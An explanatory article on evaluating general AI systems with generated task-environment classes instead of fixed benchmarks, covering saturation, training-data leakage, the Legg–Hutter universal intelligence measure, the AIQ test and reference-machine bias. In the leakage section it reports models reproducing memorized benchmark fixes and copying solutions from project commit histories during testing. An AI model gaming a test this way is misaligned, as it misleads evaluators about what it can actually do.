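# Evaluating general AI systems with classes of task-environments instead of fixed benchmark tasks

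## What is a task-environment class, and why use one instead of a fixed benchmark?

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is usually a fixed list of tasks with a way to score the results. Every system gets the same tasks, and its developers report the share it solved. An evaluator can instead describe a family of tasks in the abstract and write a program that generates concrete tasks from that description, as many as the test needs and at whatever settings are informative. Researchers have proposed versions of this approach since the 2000s, mostly for general systems, meaning those intended to cope with tasks their designers did not foresee. In 2025 and 2026, similar tests appeared for language models that work as agents, taking many steps in a game or a piece of software rather than giving one answer as a chatbot would.

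### Tasks, environments and generators

The basic vocabulary follows *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, 2016). An environment contains all the relevant objects and the rules by which they interact. A task describes the states of that environment that an agent should bring about or avoid. Together they form a task-environment. The pairing matters because the same task, such as "reach the far corner", is trivial in an empty room and hard in a maze. Work on reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, often treats the two as one object. For example, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) counts the reward function, which specifies the task, as part of the environment.

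A task-environment class is a set of task-environments that share one abstract description. A program called a generator produces concrete members of the class, called instances. The evaluator controls the generator with parameters, which are the adjustable features of the class, and a seed, a number that fixes the generator's random choices. The same parameters and seed always give the same instance. In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues proposed testing learners on "parameterized problem generators" of this kind, which explicitly include the variations a learner should be able to handle.

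A small class makes this concrete. Take a square grid of n by n cells. Vertical walls, k of them, cut it into k + 1 rooms, and each wall has one locked door. The key to each door lies somewhere the agent can get to before it needs that door. The generator also scatters d distractors, false keys that open nothing. The agent starts in the leftmost room, moves one cell at a time, picks up whatever it steps on, and has to reach a goal in the rightmost room. The parameters are n, k and d, and the seed settles where everything goes. Here are three instances (S is the start, K the key, D the door, G the goal, x a false key, # a wall):

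```
A                   B                   C
n=7 k=1 d=0         n=7 k=1 d=2         n=7 k=1 d=2
seed 1              seed 1              seed 2

. . . # . . .       . . . # . . .       . . x . # . .
. K . # . . .       . K . # . . .       . . . . # . .
. . . # . . G       . . . # . . G       . S . . # . x
. . . D . . .       x . . D . . .       . . . . # . .
. . . # . . .       . . . # . . .       . . . . # G .
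S . . # . . .       S . . # . x .       . . . . D . .
. . . # . . .       . . . # . . .       K . . . # . .
```

A and B differ in one parameter, d. If an agent reliably solves A and reliably fails B, only the false keys can explain the difference. This works only if the generator places the false keys last, because otherwise the extra random draws would change the rest of the layout too. B and C differ only in their seed, so they have the same description but different layouts. The shortest solution takes 13 moves in A and B and 12 in C, so instances with the same parameters can still differ slightly.

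Even this toy class has about 178 million distinct instances when n = 7, k = 1 and d = 2, if the wall may stand in any column except the two outermost and no two objects share a cell.

Real tests are built the same way. *Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) describes a suite of 37 generated gridworld tasks. In one of them, KeyDoorPuzzle, the number of coloured keys and doors, the grid size and the amount of backtracking all increase with the difficulty level. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) has a parameter similar to d, a "decoy budget" that sets the number of misleading candidates from 0 to 10. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), a test of agents that operate software tools, a new seed changes which users exist and what permissions they have, but not the structure of the environment.

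### A space, a distribution and a score

A test of this kind has three parts: a space of tasks, an environment distribution (the probabilities with which the evaluator draws them) and a scoring rule. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, puts all of them into one expression, which in simpler notation is a weighted sum:

$$\Phi = p_1 \bar{R}_1 + p_2 \bar{R}_2 + p_3 \bar{R}_3 + \dots$$

The sum has one term for each task in the set M. Under the distribution p, the first task is drawn with probability p₁, the second with probability p₂, and so on. R̄₁ is the tested system's score on the first task, and the bar marks an average over repeated runs, since both the system and the task may involve chance. Φ is the system's expected score on a task drawn from p.

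A fixed benchmark also fits the formula, with M as the list of tasks and p usually giving each task the same weight. With a class, the generator defines both M and p, and M is too large to test in full, so the evaluator estimates Φ from a sample.

People often forget that a system's average score depends on the distribution from which tasks are drawn. Suppose a system solves 90% of grids with no false keys and 50% of grids with two. An evaluator who draws both kinds equally often will report 70%, while one who draws nine easy grids for every hard one will report 86%. This is why Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues (2017), in *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos*, call the notion of "all tasks" meaningless without a probability distribution. An evaluator can also replace the average with the minimum score over tasks, which does not rise when easy tasks are added.

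*RoboPlayground* (2026), which turns plain-language instructions into tests for robots, defines a family of tasks using the same three parts under other names: definitions of the objects, distributions over starting arrangements, and conditions for success.

### The case against fixed tasks

The most familiar complaint about fixed benchmarks is saturation, where the best systems score so close together near the top of the scale that the scores no longer separate them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 60 language-model benchmarks by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap, then converting the result into an index from 0 to 1. The index reached 0.7 on 29 of the 60, which means the gap was less than about 0.6 standard errors. That count depends on how the error bars were calculated. To keep a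 few enormous benchmarks from dominating, the paper treated a test of 10,000 items as if it had 100, which widens the error bars. With ordinary error bars, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same band of the index.

Benchmarks can also saturate quickly. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, frontier models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark. Developers respond by switching to other benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores for them on MMLU and MATH-500, two older tests of knowledge and mathematics, though they may have other reasons for leaving a score out. When scores saturate on tasks from a generator,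 an evaluator can raise n or k and continue testing with the same generator.

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) suggests that the tasks are less to blame for saturation than they seem. Hu re-scored released runs of eight agent benchmarks and traced much of the saturation to reducing each run to pass or fail. On ALE-Bench, contest scores separate the top ten agents, but all ten tie when scored only on whether they beat the median human. In a re-run of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, models that tied on pass/fail differed more than tenfold on the quantity the tests discarded. Finer scoring would have let those fixed tasks keep distinguishing between agents without adding new tasks.

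Using a template does not make a benchmark immune to saturation either. In the sample of Akhtar and colleagues, the 14 templated benchmarks did not differ significantly from the other 46 in saturation. They advise working on refresh mechanisms and "substantive difficulty" before surface variety, which favours a generator only if its parameters change something that matters. They also point out that saturation can be good news, because the systems may have mastered the task.

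Leakage into training data is harder to fix with a fixed list of tasks. The best-documented case is in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and a model passes by writing a fix that satisfies hidden tests. To check what models had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies over 15 turns per problem. On some of the tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or the problem statement word for word. Gemini 3 Flash needed little more than a task's ID number to do this. The tests for one problem required a parameter that the problem statement never made explicit, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning which release of the software had introduced it. Leakage can also happen during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly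 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after catching models copying solutions from the projects' commit histories. With a task-environment class such as the key-and-door class, the evaluator can replace a leaked instance by drawing another seed.

Specialist systems can also do well on a fixed benchmark because someone built them for it. Hernández-Orallo describes the crudest form, the "big switch", a program that recognises which item it is facing and runs a stored solution. Researchers can also produce subtler forms without bad faith, by tuning a method on the few environments everyone uses until it reflects what they learned about them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that the small number of Atari games in the Arcade Learning Environment, long a standard test for reinforcement learning, led to overspecialisation.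 Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, call the problem "environment overfitting" and propose evaluating on many environments sampled from a distribution.

Sampling tasks from a class defeats the "big switch", a program that looks up a stored solution for each task, because storing 178 million solutions is impractical. But a short program that fetches the key, opens the door and walks to the goal would still score 100% on the whole class while being useless for anything else. A system trained on the generator's output could come close to being that program. A class therefore discourages specialization to individual tasks but not to the whole family, so its advantage over a fixed benchmark depends on how varied the family is.

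The last complaint about fixed benchmarks is that a single score does not explain failure. If a system passes half of a fixed list, the items it failed will typically be longer, more obscure and more cluttered than the ones it passed, so evaluators can't tell which feature caused the failures. With the grid, an evaluator can keep n and k constant, raise d from 0 to 10 and see where the success rate drops. An overall score also hides cases where a lower-ranked system does better on one kind of task. In Agentick, the overall leader is a small open model fine-tuned on solved examples, which scored 0.447 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a purpose-written reference program. On the tasks about adapting to new rules and noise, GPT-5 mini beat it by 0.437 to 0.350 with no training on the suite.

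### Comparing systems without identical tasks

Thórisson and colleagues argue for using classes because they think no single standard battery could compare all AI systems. When an agent takes on a task, the task, the environment and the agent, which may learn, can all change. An evaluator therefore has to hold the task and the environment constant to credit a difference in results to the agents, which seems to require giving every system the same battery. But every AI system would have to be able to take that battery, and the battery would have to separate every pair of them, which Thórisson and colleagues call "clearly an impossibility". For example, small grids with one door would separate weak learners but give every strong one full marks, while grids with a dozen doors would separate strong learners but give every weak one no marks. Even a good battery would go out of date, and until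 then it would attract systems specialized for it. Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues also call the search for a standard battery futile in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*.

This claim is too strong for many practical purposes. A company choosing between two coding models only needs a test that distinguishes them, and a fixed list of tasks can do that for a while. The dilemma matters when the systems differ greatly in kind or ability, or when the comparison has to stay valid for years.

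Thórisson and colleagues propose using tasks with known relations to each other instead of requiring identical tasks. If an evaluator knows how a two-door grid relates to a ten-door grid, they can compare one system's results on the first with another system's results on the second on a common scale. This is feasible within a single class, provided that adding doors makes the task harder for both systems. Comparing results on a grid with results on a driving task, for example, would require a general theory of tasks, and they stated clearly in 2016 that none existed.

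They model such a theory on aeronautics. An engineer designing an aircraft to carry 300 passengers across the Atlantic within eight hours runs simulations instead of counting successes on a list of representative flights. The engineer changes one condition at a time, such as wind speed, air pressure, turbulence, runway length, or angle of descent. Some runs stay well inside the expected operating range and others go to its edges. Because the effect of wind speed on a wing is known from physics, the engineer can treat the result as a fact about the design and use it later to decide whether a flight should go ahead in given weather.

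The analogy supports varying parameters, but wind speed means the same thing for every aircraft, and there is no comparable theory of what two false keys do to an agent. They might strain its memory or its attention, or, for a language model that reads the grid as text, just make the input messier. Varying a parameter is easy, but establishing what it tests takes separate evidence. Berseth is careful on this point and describes Agentick's six capability categories as diagnostic groupings, not a validated taxonomy.

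### What fixed tasks do well

A fixed list of tasks makes scores directly comparable because every system gets the same items, so none benefits from an easier draw. A generated test can achieve this by fixing its seeds. Agentick uses 25 evaluation seeds for each task at each difficulty level, for a total of 3,700 episodes that are the same for every system, and has a separate pool of 2,000 seeds per task and level for training. But the evaluation seeds are public, so until they are changed, they are effectively a fixed list with the same risk of leakage.

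People can also read a fixed list item by item. For SWE-bench Verified, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to arrive at the final 500. Such review can still miss faults. When OpenAI later audited 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, it judged 59.4% of them materially flawed, mostly because the tests rejected correct solutions. It then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of those tasks were broken too. Reviewers could at least find these faults by checking problems one at a time, whereas nobody can read 178 million grids. The evaluator has to trust the generator, and one bug in it can spoil every instance. Hernández-Orallo warns that it is hard to build a generator that rules out unusable or "Frankenstein" problems. A search program can confirm that each grid has a solution, but richer tasks are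 harder to check. According to *AutoGym* (2026), when a language model writes tasks in a single pass, often only the convoluted phrasing makes them look difficult, and models of similar ability solve them anyway.

The clearest advantage of fixed tasks is realism. The problems in SWE-bench came from programmers who needed them solved. This also caused many of the flaws, since the tests were meant to check one particular change, not to grade strangers' solutions. But OpenAI responded by asking experienced developers to write new tasks, and did not propose giving up on realistic ones. Agentick's tasks, by contrast, are all two-dimensional and turn-based, with discrete moves. Bieger and colleagues accept task-specific tests where the variation in the task is well known or controllable and the system doesn't really have to adapt. A firm that wants software to repair bugs in its own Python code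 is close to that situation, and will learn more by testing the software on a sample of its past bugs than on any number of tasks with doors and keys.

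## Can a test draw its tasks from all computable environments?

The key-and-door class has millions of instances, but one short program can solve them all. A more varied class would be harder to solve with one short program. The most varied class a computer could run contains every environment a program can simulate. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) bases a definition of machine intelligence on this class.

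They start from an informal definition, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". At each turn, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward rule specifies the task, so each environment in their sense is a complete task-environment. In chess, for example, the agent observes the position on the board and is rewarded for winning. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out from the rewards, much as an animal does in training.

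Legg and Hutter leave out environments that no program can simulate, because nobody could run a test in them and most have no structure to learn. They allow random environments, since a program can compute the probabilities of a coin toss even though it can't compute the outcome.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so a test can't give them all the same positive weight and keep the total finite. Some have to count for more than others, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones.

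### Simplicity as program length

Their measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A string of a trillion random digits has high complexity because almost no such string has a program much shorter than the string itself. The complexity of an environment is roughly the length of the shortest program that simulates it.

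Complexity in this sense differs from difficulty. In the key-and-door class, if the generator and seed stay the same, a program for a grid 1,000 cells wide is only slightly longer than one for a grid 7 cells wide, because only the number n changes. But the walk to the goal is far longer in the wider grid. Legg and Hutter give an example of the reverse, a very complex environment that is as easy as possible because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

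They weight environments by complexity to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but an intelligence test would mark 58 wrong. If simple environments carry more weight, an agent that prefers simple explanations will do better on average.

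*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The razor is also a rule for choosing between hypotheses, and using it to weight the tasks in a test requires further justification. An evaluator who knows where a system will be used has a better basis for choosing weights than program length.

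Program length also depends on the programming language. The reference machine is the language or universal computer in which the evaluator writes the environments. One universal machine can always run another's programs if it first loads a translator. Under the invariance theorem, switching machines therefore changes an object's complexity by at most the length of a translator, which is the same constant for every object. Legg and Hutter expected this constant to be small for reasonable machines.

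### The Legg–Hutter measure

The measure combines these parts in one sum:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi, \mu)$$

π is the agent, μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. K(μ) is the complexity of μ in bits, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. The result, Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), is the agent's "universal intelligence". The formula has the same form as Hernández-Orallo's weighted sum, with E as the space of tasks and 2^(−K(μ)) in place of the probability of drawing each task.

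Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. An agent that goes from complete failure to perfection in the 20-bit environment raises its overall score about as much as one that improves its reward in the 10-bit environment by 0.001.

Legg and Hutter argue informally that the measure ranks familiar kinds of agent sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher than Deep Blue, since many environments have a simple pattern to exploit. A learner that also remembers its previous action scores higher still, as does one that plans two steps ahead.

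AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score because it chooses its actions using the same weights as the measure. It considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen so far, weights each by 2^(−K), and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every object. Researchers use the measure mainly as a concept. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, uses it to describe a continuum from human-level systems to superintelligence, with AIXI as the endpoint, but does not try to calculate where any system falls on that continuum.

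### Do simple environments settle the score?

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that the measure is biased towards agents that do well in simple environments. Only finitely many programs are 100 bits or shorter, so almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits. But according to Alexander, the environments at or below 100 bits determine almost the entire score.

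Some cut-off of this kind has to exist. The weights add up to at most 1, so a finite set of the simplest environments accounts for nearly all of the total. Alexander gives 100 bits as an example without deriving it, and the true cut-off could be higher. A 20-bit environment counts for about a thousandth as much as a 10-bit one, but there can be many more 20-bit environments, so together they may count for as much as all the 10-bit ones.

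The objection is strongest for realistic tasks. Each problem in SWE-bench comes with a whole Python project. If the project's code compresses to one megabyte, the environment has a complexity of around eight million bits and therefore a weight of around 2^(−8,000,000). An agent could fix every bug in every such project without any visible effect on its score.

Alexander's alternative compares two agents through an election in which each environment counts as a vote for the agent that collected more reward in it. A mathematical device called an ultrafilter determines which sets of votes are large enough to win. With a suitable ultrafilter, no finite set of environments can decide the election, so the simple ones no longer dominate the result. Mathematicians can prove that such ultrafilters exist, but nobody can write one down. Different ultrafilters can also rank the same two agents differently,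 so the method replaces an arbitrary choice of weights with an arbitrary choice of ultrafilter. Alexander describes the method as purely theoretical.

### From a definition to a runnable test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned the definition into a test they could run, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They avoided computing K by writing programs at random. If each bit of a program comes from a fair coin toss, a particular program of 10 bits turns up with probability 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits with probability 1/1,048,576. Short programs therefore appear in the sample as often as their weights require, and a plain average of the agent's results estimates the weighted sum:

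$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\hat{V}_1 + \hat{V}_2 + \dots + \hat{V}_N\right)$$

N is the number of programs drawn, and each V̂ is the agent's reward from one run of one program. Sampling programs takes far less computation than finding the complexity of each environment. Legg and Veness compare it with the C-test, an older set of letter-sequence puzzles graded by complexity, where finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running over 2 trillion programs. The drawback is that the evaluator knows only the length of one program that produces each sampled environment, not how complex the environment is.

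The test uses BF as its reference machine. BF is a minimal programming language with eight one-character instructions that move a pointer along a tape of cells, raise or lower the number in a cell, read input, write output, and loop. It suits random sampling because valid programs are easy to generate. At each turn, the test puts the agent's latest and earlier actions on an input tape and runs the program. The first symbol the program writes becomes the reward, rescaled to between −100 and +100, and the second becomes the observation.

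The program `,..` is a complete environment of this kind. It reads an action, writes it as the reward, and writes it again as the observation. If the actions are numbered 0 to 4, action 4 earns the highest reward, and an agent that tries each action a few times will discover this.

Legg and Veness made several changes to get usable environments from random code:

- They added an instruction, `%`, that writes a random symbol to the current cell, so that environments could involve chance.
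- They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. Some programs loop forever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. About 90% of programs stayed within the limit.
- They deleted code that cancels itself out, such as `+-`, and dropped programs that lacked instructions for reading actions or writing results.
- They used the first bit of each program as a sign bit, which determines whether to reverse all the rewards.

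The sign bit sets the zero point of the scale by giving each environment a twin with the opposite rewards. An agent that acts at random behaves the same way in both twins, so its expected score over the whole test is zero. A learning agent can do better because it can detect which twin it is in and change its behaviour. Environments that give the same reward whatever the agent does don't raise any agent's score, because a gain of 60 per turn in one twin cancels a loss of 60 per turn in the other.

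With these changes, the test covers only the computable environments that a BF program can run quickly, and only for a fixed number of turns. Legg and Veness found that raising the step limit had no measurable effect, so the limit itself seems to have made little difference.

Legg and Veness's sample of 200,000 programs also provides some evidence on Alexander's objection. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. Programs of under five symbols made dull environments, while many of those with 30 symbols seemed "quite incomprehensible" to Legg and Veness. At a little over three bits per symbol, 30 symbols come to about 100 bits, which is Alexander's cut-off. So even if environments below 100 bits determine the score, people cannot make sense of some of them. But an incomprehensible environment is not necessarily a good test, and none of these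 environments comes close to a software project.

### What the agents scored

Legg and Veness tested six agents, all of them small learning algorithms. In episodes of 100,000 turns, they ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | Picks any action with equal probability |
| Freq | Picks the action with the best average reward so far, ignores observations, and sometimes experiments |
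| Q(0) | Learns how good each action is in each situation |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also gives credit to earlier actions that led up to a reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Builds a predictive model of the environment and simulates possible futures, as a rough approximation of AIXI |

Legg and Veness expected this order. When they gave MC-AIXI more simulations per move, its score rose consistently. Letting it use a longer history stopped helping at a depth of about eight, though the error bars were too wide to be sure.

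In shorter episodes, MC-AIXI did worse relative to the other agents, whose order stayed the same, apparently because its more elaborate model takes longer to learn. The evaluator chooses the episode length, which the formula for Υ doesn't specify. Two evaluators could therefore use the same programs and disagree about whether MC-AIXI is the best agent.

The test ranked the six agents as expected, but this is weak evidence that it measures intelligence, because the agents were easy to rank in advance. The result does rule out gross failures, such as Freq outscoring every other agent. Legg and Veness acknowledge that no experiment can confirm that such a test is correct.

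Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, repeated the experiments. The results matched the originals well for Freq and the three Q-learners but not for MC-AIXI. Changing the number of available actions had some effect on the results, whereas Legg and Veness had reported only slower learning. Vadinský judged the test reliable overall but noted that the differences between agents were small, so its environments may not be complex enough.

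The later paper *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) supports the same conclusion. It tested two methods from deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error. Given enough training, both reached about the same maximum AIQ as classical Q-learning, a far simpler method. Scores differed greatly only when training was short. The test therefore measured how fast these agents learned, but hardly distinguished between them in what they could eventually do.

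### How the reference machine can decide the ranking

All these experiments used BF. In another language, different environments would have short programs. Legg and Veness point out that a machine resembling Lisp, a language built around lists, would give more weight to environments that lists describe compactly, and one resembling Prolog, a language for logical rules, to environments with a logical structure. A developer could then raise an agent's score by making it good at lists or at logic.

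The invariance theorem does little to limit how much the choice of reference machine affects an environment's weight. It limits the change in complexity to the length of a translator between machines, but the weight depends exponentially on complexity, so a 20-bit translator can change it by a factor of about a million. *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011) showed that the measure cannot be unbiased without some constraint on the reference machine. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) explains that an evaluator can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any single environment by picking the right machine.

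The choice of reference machine matters less over time for pure prediction. A system that predicts the next symbol in a sequence sees the correct answer whatever it guessed, so the data gradually override its initial weights. Predictors based on different reference machines therefore converge, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes. An agent that acts has no such guarantee, because it sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter (2015) used this difference in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* to show how badly the measure can go wrong.

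Their simplest construction makes AIXI fail. They take AIXI as defined on an ordinary reference machine and find its first action. They then define an environment that gives no reward, ever, to an agent that starts with that action, and full reward forever to any other agent. Finally, they score agents using a new reference machine that gives this environment 99% of the weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.01, while every agent with a different first action scores at least 0.99, however foolish it is otherwise. AIXI behaves as it did before because it still uses the original machine's weights, while the test uses the new ones.

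They also prove the opposite kind of result, that for any computable policy, some reference machine brings the policy's score as close to the maximum as the evaluator likes. A computable policy is any rule for choosing actions that a program can carry out, such as "always do nothing".

The proof uses what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior. They define an environment ν that matches the ordinary weighted mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives zero reward from then on. The new reference machine gives ν a weight of 1/2 and multiplies the ordinary mixture's weight by ε/2, where ε is a small number such as 0.01.

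An AIXI agent built on this machine starts out about 99% sure that it is in ν. If it deviates from the policy, it expects zero reward with 99% probability and at most 1 with the remaining 1%, so its expected reward is below 0.01. If it follows the policy, it expects whatever the policy would ordinarily earn, say 0.3. It therefore follows the policy and never learns whether it is in ν, because ν and the ordinary mixture produce identical observations unless it deviates.

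AIXI has the maximum score on its own reference machine by definition. Leike and Hutter choose ε small enough that AIXI now copies the policy for as long as the rewards matter, so the policy must score close to the maximum too. The policy may still collect little reward, but no other agent can do much better under those weights, because they favor environments that penalize any other behavior.

Leike and Hutter show that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. For any policy, they can construct computable "buddy environments" that reward it and punish a rival. To rank agents over a class this wide, the evaluator therefore has to choose weights for the environments, and that choice can determine the result.

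### Would a natural machine behave well?

The usual reply is that nobody would choose such an unnatural machine, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents, and that the order of their simple example agents would not change much between natural choices of machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural.

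One proposal is to require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and some standard one. This doesn't exclude the dogmatic machine. When ε is 0.01, that machine can run the ordinary machine's programs by adding about 7 bits to each. The translator in the other direction has to describe the policy, but a policy like "always do nothing" has a short description. The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard. Müller tried to define natural machines by how easily they simulate one another, which required a stable set of weights over all machines, but no such set exists.

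Legg and Hutter also suggested limiting the size of the reference machine, for example by preferring one with few internal states. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing a code for describing ordinary machines. It suggests that it is easier to argue that a code is natural than that a machine is, but does not claim that this solves the problem.

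Another reply, which Legg and Veness repeat from the original proposal, is to let agents practise on sample environments before the test. This would help AIXI in the first construction, because a few failed episodes would reveal which opening move the test penalises. It would not obviously help an agent with a dogmatic prior, since that agent avoids the experiments that would correct the prior. Practice would also make the score partly reflect familiarity with the test's distribution.

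The experimental evidence for natural machines is thin. Legg and Veness call their result "one data point", though they are somewhat encouraged that BF was the first and only machine they tried. They varied it slightly, using between 2 and 20 symbols and swapping the order of reward and observation, and got qualitatively similar results. Vadinský's replication casts some doubt on even this result, and the later tests of deep reinforcement learning also used BF. A more informative experiment would run the same agents on several independently designed machines and check whether the agents rank in the same order on each.

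More recent theoretical work mostly accepts that the choice of machine is arbitrary. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which develops a theory of agents that learn alongside other agents, concedes that it replaces an arbitrary choice of initial beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that researchers agree on one machine as a "Schelling point", an option people can settle on because they expect others to do the same. This would make results comparable, but the shared machine could still be biased.

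*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers a firmer guarantee, but only for systems trained to predict sequences. A predictor trained on tasks weighted by one machine has the same form of error bound on tasks weighted by another. If task complexities differ by up to c bits between the two machines, the bound multiplies the predictor's training error by as much as 4^c. A 10-bit difference gives a factor of about a million, so the guarantee has little practical use unless the machines are very similar or the training error is tiny. It also doesn't cover agents that choose what to explore, for which Leike and Hutter's constructions cause problems.

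Legg and Veness also consider a deliberately complex machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. Environments resembling the real world would then have short programs and large weights, so a high score would be better evidence of useful ability. They started with BF because the complex machine is far harder to develop. Anyone who builds one will have to decide which features of the world to include and how common each should be, just as the designer of a much narrower task-environment class does.

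## What happened when people and a simple algorithm took the same generated test?

Legg and Veness tested only programs, and the ranking of those programs was easy to guess. A test meant for every kind of agent should also work on people. In 2011, researchers in Spain and Australia gave 20 people and a simple learning algorithm the same generated environments, and the algorithm scored about as well as the people. The test was based on the theory in *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010).

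### Making the universal measure practical

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted one test for animals, people and machines, at any level of ability and any speed. They kept the Legg–Hutter measure's idea of averaging an agent's performance over computable environments, but changed how the evaluator chooses and scores those environments.

Many simple programs give the same reward whatever the agent does, so they can't distinguish between agents. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore admit only "reward-sensitive" environments, in which the agent always has at least two courses of action that lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. The agent can still make irreversible mistakes, such as going through a door and never getting back, as long as its later choices still affect its reward. Draughts fails this condition because some positions are lost whatever the player does. An evaluator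 can fix this by giving more points for losing in 45 moves than in 25.

Rewards range from −1 to 1, and a random agent's expected reward must be zero in every environment. Legg and Veness's sign bit achieves this only across pairs of environments. The score is the average reward, because if all rewards were positive and the evaluator added them up, an agent that acted quickly and blindly could outscore a slow, careful one.

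Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also replaced Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general, with a measure that includes running time:

$$Kt^{max}(\mu) = \min_p \left\{ \text{length of } p + \log(\text{longest response time of } p) \right\}$$

Here p ranges over the programs that simulate the environment μ, and the response time is the number of computing steps p needs to respond to an action. An evaluator can compute this measure by limiting the number of interactions. If the logarithm is to base 2, an environment with a 30-bit program that always responds within 1,024 steps has a complexity of at most 40. Environments that respond more slowly count as more complex, so they appear less often.

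These changes still leave the evaluator to choose how complex the environments should be and how long the agent should spend in each. A setting that suits a person might be hopeless for a crude program. The "anytime" test makes these choices as it runs:

1. Start at complexity level 1, with a time slot of one microsecond.
2. Pick an environment near the current level that the agent has not met before.
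3. Let the agent act until the slot ends, and record its average reward.
4. Multiply the level by 1 + reward/2. At level 8, a reward of 0.5 leads to level 10 and a reward of −0.5 to level 6.
5. Make the slot half as long again and return to step 2.

The evaluator can stop at any point and average the reward over all the environments used so far. A longer test gives a more reliable score. Changing the level in proportion to the reward also stops an agent from cheating by failing very slightly, dropping back to easy environments and collecting high rewards there. To drop far, the agent has to accept large negative rewards, which count towards its score.

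The first time slot is tiny to allow for agents of unknown speed, but this penalizes slow ones. The slot reaches one second only after about 35 environments, and a 20-minute test has time for only about 50. A person would therefore score zero on roughly the first 35 and could not average much more than 0.3. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want speed to count, but they allow other starting values and define a version that counts steps instead of time.

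### The class Λ

Hernández-Orallo designed a class of task-environments called Λ (lambda) to meet these conditions. Each environment in Λ is a set of cells linked by arrows. Each arrow stands for an action, so action 1 might lead from cell 3 to cell 7. One action always leaves the agent where it is, and the agent can reach every cell from every other cell.

Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues explain in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* that an ordinary grid would have been simpler but biased. People and many animals have a built-in sense of direction and distance. Programmers could give software the same sense, which would raise its score without making it more intelligent in general.

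Two special agents, Good and Evil, move around the cells. Good leaves positive rewards and Evil leaves negative ones. The tested agent collects any reward in the cell it enters, and uncollected rewards halve at every step. The agent is not told which one is Good. Good and Evil start in random cells, never share a cell, and run the same program.

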